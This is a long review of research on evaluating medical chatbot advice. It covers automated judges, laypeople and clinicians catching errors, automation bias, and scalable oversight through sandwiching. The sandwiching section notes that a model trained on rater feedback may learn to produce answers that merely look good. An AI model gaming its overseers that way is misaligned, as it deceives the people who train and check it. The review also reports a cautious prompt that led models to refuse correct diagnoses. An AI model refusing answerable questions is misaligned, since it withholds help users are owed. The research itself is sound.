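Automated evaluators can judge well without an answer key. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Gemini's verdicts had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, compared with 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. But agreement varied by criterion, from 0.34 on one called "Embellishes" to 0.97 on whether the reply lacked a referral. Deciding what counts as embellishment takes more judgment than checking whether a reply contains a referral.

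*PatientAgentBench* (2026) also reports fairly favourable results. A panel of models marked health chatbots on six qualities and came within one point of clinicians' marks 79% to 93% of the time, usually marking more strictly than the clinicians. On the quality of triage, the panel agreed with clinicians more often than clinicians agreed with each other. Agreement was lowest on clinical safety, and counting marks one point apart as agreement is generous.

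In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models came closer to expert panels' scores than a second human panel did. The second human panel rescored only 30 cases, and the study covers diagnosis, which more often has one right answer than treatment does. The result applies to live use only if the models worked without a reference diagnosis.

A general rubric can also hide leniency. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini mark 1,272 scripted conversations about cancer treatment. In some of them, the user promoted an unproven remedy or doubted a standard treatment. The rubric awarded up to 12 points for criteria such as accurate evidence, safety warnings and refusing to write promotional material.

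Two medically trained annotators rated 88 pilot conversations and settled their disagreements. They rated 42 conversations (47.7%) "Strong", while GPT-5 Mini rated 61 (69.3%) "Strong". The annotators rated only two "Weak", so this check can't show whether the evaluator catches the worst conversations.

In the main study, GPT-5 Mini rated 14.4% of conversations unsafe when the user's view conflicted with the evidence, and 5.1% when it didn't. Kouzy and colleagues think the real rates are probably higher. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than either rate, as long as the evaluator was about equally lenient with both.

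Leniency can be harder to see when researchers count a match with any one annotator as agreement. GPT-5 Mini matched at least one of the two annotators on 86% of marks. For the accuracy of the evidence, it matched at least one annotator 81% of the time but each annotator individually only 63% to 65% of the time. Li and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an evaluator's agreement was 0.83 with at least one expert but 0.51 with the majority.

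### When the question leaves out facts

If the woman with the burning pain doesn't say whether she is pregnant, a safe answer would ask or say that the advice depends on it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether evaluators can recognise answers that handle such gaps well.

Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply to each. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. A reply passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them.

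| Who accepts the reply | Share of 50 replies accepted | Kappa with the stricter clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 |
| At least two of the four models | 82% | 0.30 |
| At least three of the four models | 70% | 0.39 |
| All four models | 62% | 0.56 |
| The more lenient clinician | 70% | 0.47 |
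| The stricter clinician | 52% | |

All four models were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The size of the problem therefore depends on which clinician is right.

Combining the models didn't help much either. The best rule, requiring all four to accept a reply, did about as well as Grok 4.3 alone. Of the 31 replies that all four accepted, the stricter clinician rejected eight and the more lenient one rejected five. In the psychosis study, too, the majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for Gemini alone.

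With only 50 replies, the differences between these kappas could easily be due to chance. The deletions were also crude. Most cut the message in the middle of a word, and 14 of the 33 distinct messages behind the replies could still be answered. Restricting the analysis to clinical questions that really lacked necessary information made the models look even more lenient, but Afrasyab alone decided which questions those were.

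### Evaluators that flag too much

Other evaluators are too strict, which can distort the results of a safety measure. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) gave each of four models 300 clinical questions under two prompts. One prompt asked for an accurate and safe answer. The other told the model to list the evidence it had and lacked, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was insufficient.

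GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, judged 49.3% of replies to the plain prompt overconfident, compared with 24.7% of replies to the cautious one, a drop of about 25 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same replies, the drop was only 13 points. Both evaluators found that the cautious prompt reduced overconfidence, but their estimates of the reduction differed by nearly a factor of two.

Over the whole study, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 replies that Claude Sonnet 5 passed, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged only 15 that GPT-5.4-nano passed. Physicians reviewed a sample of these disputed replies, and the two whose ratings Afrasyab kept agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 46 that they could judge. Afrasyab excluded a third physician's ratings from that sample because 79 of the 90 explanations used nearly identical wording.

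In a separate sample of 66 replies, a majority of physicians considered six unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six, but also 27 of the 60 safe ones. Claude Sonnet 5 raised far fewer false alarms, but only one of the replies it judged in that sample was unsafe, so its miss rate is unknown.

The evaluators also couldn't detect when the cautious prompt made models too cautious, because an evaluator that looks only for overconfidence counts a needless refusal as safe. On 330 cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% because the models more often declined to give one. The drop was 2 points for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another automated evaluator produced these figures, and no clinician has checked them.

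Evaluators can differ in strictness even when they have a rubric. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that, on one set of diagnostic cases, GPT-5's marks averaged 15 points below physicians', while Gemini 3.1 Pro's average matched theirs. Researchers therefore can't correct for leniency by subtracting the same amount from every evaluator's marks.

### What a filter would catch

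An evaluator could still be useful for choosing which answers a clinician should read. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which seriously depart from accepted practice. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% checks them all:

caught = 0.60 × 50 = 30

missed = 50 − 30 = 20

false alarms = 0.10 × 950 = 95

Clinicians would have to read 125 flagged answers to find 30 bad ones, whereas 125 answers picked at random would contain about six. But 20 of the 875 unflagged answers, which nobody would read, would still be bad. That is 2.3%, down from 5% before the check, but still too many to call the unread answers safe.

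When serious errors are rarer, a larger share of the filter's flags are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were bad, the same filter would catch six of them and raise 99 false alarms.

The evaluators in the studies above would create more work. The table applies their measured error rates to the same 1,000 answers:

| Evaluator | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 30 | 20 | 95 |
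| GPT-5 Mini, as it judged completeness on HealthBench | 34 | 16 | about 350 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, as it judged overconfidence | 50 | 0 | about 430 |

These figures indicate only the scale of the problem, because incompleteness and overconfidence are not the same as a serious departure from accepted practice. GPT-5.4-nano caught all six unsafe replies, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 61%, in which case it would miss about 20 of the 50.

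A hospital can set the cut-off based on how many answers its clinicians can read carefully and how bad the missed errors are likely to be.

### One model revising another's advice

An evaluator can also correct an answer instead of flagging it. Wu and colleagues tested this on the NOHARM cases with three leading models. They had a model revise its own answer, revise a different model's answer, or combine several independent answers. They used the physicians' ratings only to score the final advice.

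Revision often improved the advice, but only when a strong model did the final review. A poor combination of models could produce worse advice than the best model alone. Teams of models from different developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did better than models from one developer reviewing their own work. Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different developers make partly different errors, so one can correct another's.

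This is the most promising evidence for checking without a key. Revision may have helped more than adding judges, which made little difference, because a reviewer can act on a good suggestion from just one model, while a majority vote overrules a problem that only one model notices. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so a reviewer could improve an answer a lot just by adding what was missing. In Afrasyab's study of missing information, the best voting rule also let a single model's objection decide the outcome.

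But a patient or doctor can't tell from the revision which answers are still wrong. The final advice was better on average, but in some cases the reviewer may have removed a correct recommendation or added a harmful one. A hospital that used a reviewing model would still need clinicians to check a sample of the revised answers.

### Checking the sources

Many medical AI tools cite guidelines and articles, which an automated checker can use in place of an answer key. SourceCheckup, for example, splits an answer into separate statements and has a language model check whether the cited source supports each one. As with a key, the checker only has to compare two texts.

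A source check would have caught Grok 3's answer about Ménière's disease, which cited the American guideline in support of a therapy that the guideline recommends against. It could also catch invented references, because there would be no source to retrieve.

Even so, advice can be wrong when its citation is correct. The Kenyan newborn program sometimes linked to the right page but gave the wrong advice for a particular baby, and a checker that compares the advice only with the page could miss such errors. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate citations in NOHARM, so the lower rate of severe errors among tools that look up sources doesn't show that those tools' citations were accurate.

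The system that gives the advice also chooses the source. Advice telling an English patient to take nitrofurantoin for five days would pass if it linked to the American guideline, and advice that matched an outdated guideline would also pass. To catch these problems, the checker needs a list of approved sources, and somebody has to keep it current.

Omissions are again the hardest errors to catch, because a missing statement has no citation to check. An answer that named the right antibiotic and linked to NICE's guideline would pass even if it didn't mention fever.

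## Experiments with laypeople judging medical advice

A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home usually has no clinician or automated evaluator to check the answer, so only the patient can notice a mistake. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month.

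Experiments with laypeople have measured several abilities that are easy to confuse. One is telling whether a doctor or a machine wrote a piece of advice, which doesn't show whether the advice is good. Another is telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice, which is what a checker has to do. A third is acting correctly on advice, which people can fail to do even when the advice is right.

### Rating answers from doctors and GPT-3

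Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the first two abilities in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's medical questions, and had OpenAI's model GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate. The researchers used these verdicts to sort 84 answers into a high-accuracy group and 66 into a low-accuracy group.

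The researchers then recruited 300 people online for three experiments. Each person read ten questions, each with one answer. The answers were drawn from 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy answers by GPT-3 and 30 low-accuracy answers by GPT-3. In the first experiment, people guessed the source of each answer. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
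|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed the source correctly | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People guessed the source no better than chance, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

People rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, a finding that attracted attention. But the doctors' answers were a weak benchmark. Some were terse and full of typos, and people found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. When other physicians rated both sets without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

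Comparing the two groups of AI answers is a better test of whether laypeople can spot bad advice. Participants called 13% of the low-accuracy answers invalid and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. If calling an answer invalid counts as flagging it, their sensitivity was 13% and their specificity 95%, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.54. Among 1,000 chatbot answers of which 50 were bad, people with those rates would flag six or seven of the bad ones and about 48 of the others.

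One of the printed examples shows why such errors are hard to notice. A user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air around it. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to. Its answer is cautious and easy to read, and a reader who doesn't know what causes the condition has no reason to doubt it.

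The physicians' labels make the test harder than it sounds. Each physician answered "yes" (3 points), "maybe" (2) or "no" (1), and answers that totaled 9 or less went into the low-accuracy group. One "yes" and three "maybes" add up to 9, so some answers may have been put in this group without any physician answering "no". The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. Physicians who knew the source rated AI answers lower than doctors' answers, while those who didn't know rated the two about the same, so some "low-accuracy" answers may have been better than their label.

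*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, an MIT Media Lab study published in NEJM AI in 2025, reports a "high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice". However, physicians rated the answers for accuracy, and nobody rated how much harm they could do. Participants were also no more inclined to follow the low-accuracy answers than the others.

GPT-3 is very old, so the 44% of its answers that fell into the low-accuracy group doesn't show how often current chatbots are wrong. Its answers were also only about 40 words long, and nobody could ask it follow-up questions. The model's age matters less for the study's findings about readers, because an answer's source doesn't change whether it is wrong. Shekar and colleagues expect people to have the same trouble with newer models. That seems likely, since newer models write at least as fluently, but mistakes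 in a long answer with caveats and links could be easier or harder to spot.

### Photographs of moles

A chatbot can also give reasons for its answer, which might help a layperson judge it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 people who had no medical background. Each person judged from photographs whether each of 12 skin marks was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole), both with and without the AI's verdict. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on 10 and wrong on 2.

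Everyone saw the AI's verdict and confidence. Some people saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
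| Verdict only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the university's account of the study, the lead author describes these effects of written explanations as a gain of "about 13%" and a loss of "about 21%". The paper also writes them with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. It describes the overall rise from 69.7% to 75.8% as 6.1%, which is the difference between the two figures. The numbers for written explanations also add up on that scale, since the AI was right on 10 photographs out of 12:

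(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) = 7.7

So written explanations helped overall, but only because the AI was usually right. If the gain when it was right and the loss when it was wrong stayed the same, the AI would have to be right more than about 61% of the time for people to do better with written explanations than with no AI.

Wrong verdicts lowered people's accuracy more than correct verdicts raised it, partly because people were already right about 70% of the time without help. A correct verdict could therefore add at most about 30 percentage points, while a wrong one could take away up to about 70. But accuracy fell further when a wrong verdict came with a written explanation than when people saw the verdict alone, so the explanation did not help them catch the mistake.

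In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma. Its explanation included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is one of the signs doctors look for. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented features, and more often contained features that were only partly present or unclear in the photograph. A layperson who checks such an explanation against the photograph may well see the features described and take this as confirmation that the AI is right.

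The quality of the AI's explanation made little difference to how persuasive it was. When the AI was right, people trusted written explanations more than other kinds, and the gap was clearest for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

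Most of the gain in accuracy came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since half the photographs showed moles and half melanomas, the overall rise of 6.1 points implies a rise of only about one point for melanomas. The AI therefore mainly helped people avoid mistaking harmless moles for cancer, and hardly reduced the number of cancers they missed, which is the more dangerous mistake.

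A separate part of the study gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong AI advice barely changed their accuracy. But without help their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change, and the result is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This comparison is fairer because both groups did the same task. However, one of the measures partly reflects how much people knew as well as how much they deferred, because it classed people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. If the AI got two cases wrong, someone who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of missing both, and could then be classed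 as deferential.

The experiment also tested only diagnosis from a photograph, with no medical history and no treatment to choose. GPT-4V is an old model, and the researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made its explanations sound more confident.

### Advice that sounds right

People who can't check advice against medical knowledge may check it against what they already believe. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested this with 1,502 American adults. Everyone read fictional conversations in which a person asked for health advice and got answers supposedly from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

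In two of the conversations, the advice either matched common expectations or went against them. A person with chest discomfort was told either to seek emergency care at once or, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely, to treat acid reflux. A person trying to lower their cholesterol was told either to cut down on saturated fat or that full-fat dairy was fine if they ate fewer carbohydrates. The researchers intended all of this advice to be accurate.

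People rated the credibility of the expected advice at 3.46 on a five-point scale and the unexpected advice at 3.12. The source of the advice mattered about as much, with the nurse's advice scoring 3.53, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. The source mattered less when people rated, on a four-point scale, whether the person should follow the advice. Those ratings differed by 0.28 points between expected and unexpected advice, but by only about 0.15 between the nurse and either AI.

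The effect of the source may even be overstated, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly say who gave the advice. Someone reading a health website may not notice whether a nurse or a program wrote the answer.

All the advice was meant to be accurate, so the experiment did not test whether people can detect errors, but it does suggest which errors they would notice. Someone who judges advice by whether it sounds familiar is comparing it with a rough memory of accepted practice. This works for advice that contradicts common knowledge, such as treating a suspected heart attack with herbal tea, but works badly for exceptions and for rules that have changed. A woman who believes that a course of antibiotics should always last a week might distrust NICE's three-day course of nitrofurantoin and accept seven days from a chatbot.

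The preference for expected advice was stronger in the chest pain case (0.48 points) than in the cholesterol case (0.20 points). Landrum and colleagues suggest that people rely more on gut reactions when the stakes are high. But the stronger preference may reflect sensible caution rather than poor judgment of accuracy. A reader who can't verify that a heart attack is unlikely has good reason to prefer the emergency room, because an unnecessary visit does much less harm than an untreated heart attack.

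### Using a chatbot to decide what to do

The trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether people could use a chatbot's advice. The researchers did not plant errors for people to find. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from a range that ran from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

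The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked them to imagine they were the patient. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use anything they normally would at home. Most people in the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

The chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when researchers gave them the full scenario directly. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

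The gap was much smaller for deciding what to do next. On their own, the chatbots chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Someone who always followed the chatbots' own choice would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. One reason is that people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. People then left about half or more of the chatbots' relevant suggestions out of their final answers.

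The trial also provides a rough test of whether people could pick out the better suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have kept the share at 34.0%, so people's judgment improved it by less than five percentage points.

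People in the Oxford trial often ignored correct suggestions, while people in the study of moles often followed wrong ones. Both would happen if people can't reliably tell good advice from bad. They are likely to accept a single confident verdict whether or not it is right, but when they see several possibilities, they have to choose and may drop the right one.

Bean and colleagues found conversations in which users steered a chatbot away from a mistake, and one person apparently withheld some information to test its suggestions. Users could spot other mistakes without medical knowledge, such as when a chatbot recommended that someone in Britain call Australia's emergency number. But two people justified their decisions by treating the chatbot like a person, one of them because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

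In one example, two people described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each person saw only their own answer, so neither could have noticed the inconsistency, though asking the same question twice might have revealed it.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are old. Newer models may do better, particularly if they prompt users for symptoms they haven't mentioned. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether better medical knowledge would help real users. The chatbots in the trial already had enough medical knowledge to name a relevant condition almost every time, so a lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. The participants were healthy people reading a description, and somebody who has the headache might describe it better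 or be too frightened to think clearly.

### Helping non-experts check a model that knows more

Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), proposed studying how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, with medical advice as her main example. GPT-3 had learned from so much text about illness that it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Cotra asked how to train it to give "the best health advice it can give" with feedback from people who may "understand less" than it does (quoted in Bensinger, *MIRI comments on Cotra's "Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models"*).

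The design became known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts train or correct the model, using whatever tools the researchers can devise. Doctors don't help with this, and none of their data is used for training. They only judge the advice afterwards, which shows whether the non-experts got good advice out of the model. Training the model on doctors' answers, as one commenter suggested, might produce good advice, but researchers would not learn how to supervise a system when no expert is available.

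Another commenter objected that a model trained on human feedback may learn to produce answers that look good to raters, whether or not they are good. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, but thought researchers could find ways to go beyond plain human feedback. Ratings collected by Shekar and colleagues suggest the problem is serious, since laypeople rated high-accuracy AI answers only 0.2 points more trustworthy than low-accuracy ones on a five-point scale. Training a model on such ratings would do little to reward accuracy. It would do more to reward being easy to understand, because people rated their understanding of both kinds of AI answer at least half a point higher than their understanding of the doctors' answers.

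The commenter who raised this objection also compared the problem to that of a business owner who knows what a contract is for but can't tell whether the lawyer has written it well. The commenter argued that people have faced this problem for centuries and still have no good solution. Patients are in much the same position with their doctors, as are jurors with expert witnesses in malpractice trials.

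The Oxford trial and the study of moles resemble the last part of Cotra's design. In both, laypeople worked with a model that outperformed them, and the researchers marked the results against medical judgments that the participants hadn't seen. Neither study used the laypeople's feedback to train the model, so they test only whether a person and a model together give good answers.

One commenter on Cotra's essay suggested the modest standard of whether people do better with the tool than without it. By that standard, the AI helped in the study of moles, where accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but not in the Oxford trial. A stricter standard is whether the person and the model together do better than the model alone, as they should if the person catches some of its mistakes. The combination fell short of this in both studies. The AI alone was right about 83.3% of the mole photographs, so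 people would have done better by accepting every verdict. In the Oxford trial, people using the chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone.

But neither study gave people much help with finding mistakes. The Oxford participants had an ordinary chat window, and the written explanations in the study of moles supported only the AI's verdict. Xu and colleagues suggest other designs, such as showing how uncertain the AI is in each case, or having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. The evidence for having people answer first is mixed. Among laypeople, the share who deferred to the AI was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw its verdict first, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the order didn't affect final accuracy.

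Giving laypeople the text of the relevant guideline would be more promising. With it, they could catch an error like Grok 3's about Ménière's disease. None of these experiments gave people a guideline to compare an answer with, so the results may understate what laypeople could do with the right text. A guideline would not help with every mistake. The person with the severe headache, for example, would first have to know to look for the guideline on bleeding around the brain.

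### What only the patient knows

Patients have an advantage over any outside expert when advice depends on facts about themselves. If a chatbot's answer assumes that the woman with the bladder infection isn't pregnant, she can tell whether that is true, while a specialist reading the same conversation can only guess. But she may not know that a fact matters unless somebody asks. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason, and argue that chatbots for patients will need the same skill.

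A layperson can also judge whether the advice fits what she wants. Some decisions have no single medically correct answer, and a treatment that follows the guideline can still be wrong for someone who would rather avoid its side effects. But people may not notice when advice on such decisions pushes them in one direction. Landrum and colleagues included a conversation about whether to freeze one's eggs, with one version that was neutral, one that favoured starting a family and conceiving naturally, and one that stressed reproductive autonomy. The typical participant saw no political bias in any of the three. People did find the version about starting a family less credible than the other two, so they may have reacted to the slant without identifying it as political.

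Finally, a patient knows whether she can follow the advice. Chinese doctors departed from Watson's recommendations when patients couldn't afford the drugs, but someone had to tell the doctors that. In the bladder case, a chatbot might suggest 50 mg of nitrofurantoin four times a day, which NICE accepts when the slow-release form is unavailable. A doctor could confirm the dose, but only the woman knows whether she would remember to take it four times a day while working night shifts.

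The mole study's lead author would like chatbots to prepare patients for this part of the conversation. He told Columbia DBMI that patients should arrive with what they have noticed, what they have learned, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. The woman with the bladder infection could tell her doctor that she has no fever, took trimethoprim last month and works nights, and ask whether her kidneys are healthy enough for nitrofurantoin.

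## Experiments with clinicians reviewing AI advice

The panels behind NOHARM and HealthBench show what clinicians can judge under good conditions, but they are weaker evidence of what a busy doctor would catch. A specialist who rates answers for a test set has time, a scale to apply and no patient waiting, while a doctor who gets AI advice during treatment often has only minutes to accept, change or reject it.

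Doctors reviewing AI advice can accept wrong advice, which lowers their sensitivity as checkers, or reject correct advice, which lowers their specificity. A rise in their overall accuracy doesn't show how often they make each error, because an AI that is usually right will help even doctors who accept everything it suggests.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing the answers and sources from CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

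When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35%). So the physicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Physicians usually kept their own right answer when they thought that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong one (23 of 25 decisions), but much less often when they thought that at least one source did (8 of 23). Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, and physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. Trusting a supportive source was reasonable on average, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support, compared with 65.8% of the others.

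### 499 disagreements about ears

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, studied how clinicians of different seniority respond when an AI disagrees with them. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors at a Korean hospital looked at 100 photographs of eardrums and chose one of three main diagnoses for each: chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they saw the same photographs with the AI's diagnosis attached. The table covers the cases where a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

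| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 50 (65.8%) | 157 (84.0%) | 188 (79.7%) | 395 (79.2%) |
| Right after accepting | 48 (96.0%) | 152 (96.8%) | 179 (95.2%) | 379 (95.9%) |
| Rejected the AI's diagnosis | 26 (34.2%) | 30 (16.0%) | 48 (20.3%) | 104 (20.8%) |
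| Right after rejecting | 11 (42.3%) | 14 (46.7%) | 8 (16.7%) | 33 (31.7%) |

The doctors were right in 412 of the 499 disagreements (379 + 33), or 83%. The AI alone was right on 95 of the 100 photographs. Together with the other published counts, this implies it was right in about 445 of the disagreements, or 89%. The doctors would therefore have done better by accepting every suggestion. About two-thirds of the suggestions they rejected were correct.

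Accuracy did not rise steadily with seniority. Senior residents finished with the highest accuracy, 93.8%, compared with 89.7% for professors and 86.6% for junior residents. Professors accepted the AI's diagnosis least often, but more than half of their rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. There were only three professors, so their results may reflect those individuals more than professors in general. The junior residents' rejections are clearer evidence of a problem, because only one in six led to the right diagnosis.

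The comparison has other weaknesses. Every doctor worked without the AI first, so practice or memory may explain some of the improvement. Doctors also changed their minds for no apparent reason. In 33 cases, a doctor chose the correct diagnosis without the AI, then chose a wrong one three months later despite seeing the AI's correct answer. The AI was wrong on only five photographs, too few to show how well doctors catch its mistakes.

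The doctors also spent a median of three seconds on each photograph, and the AI gave no reasons. Reviewing a treatment plan, which can be partly right or incomplete, is a different task.

### When researchers plant the errors

Researchers can test how well doctors catch mistakes in AI advice by inserting errors into it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned such a trial in Pakistan. The 44 participating physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

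*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct was 18.3 percentage points lower with flawed advice.

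These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the flawed advice had no effect on the other three, reasoning scores on the affected cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

The training did not prevent automation bias, but every participant had received it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so the flawed advice may have left physicians worse off than no advice would have, or may only have reduced the benefit of using AI.

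Experience offers partial protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

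Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. They replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a comparable figure of 0.2% from a trial of AI help with lung pathology. Both percentages are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. A low figure therefore doesn't show that the doctors were alert, because the AI may seldom have been wrong.

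The tumour-cell study also compared assessments with and without time pressure. Doctors under time pressure gave in to wrong advice about as often as those without it, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did. In the study, following the AI corrected an initial mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

Warnings can help clinicians review AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training saw six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them with planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a coloured traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

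Warning physicians is a practical use for an automated evaluator, because they can take a warning seriously without having to obey it. But the trial tested both kinds of information together, so either could have produced the benefit. Errors that researchers insert may also be easier for a model to detect than errors that another model makes, because different models miss some of the same errors.

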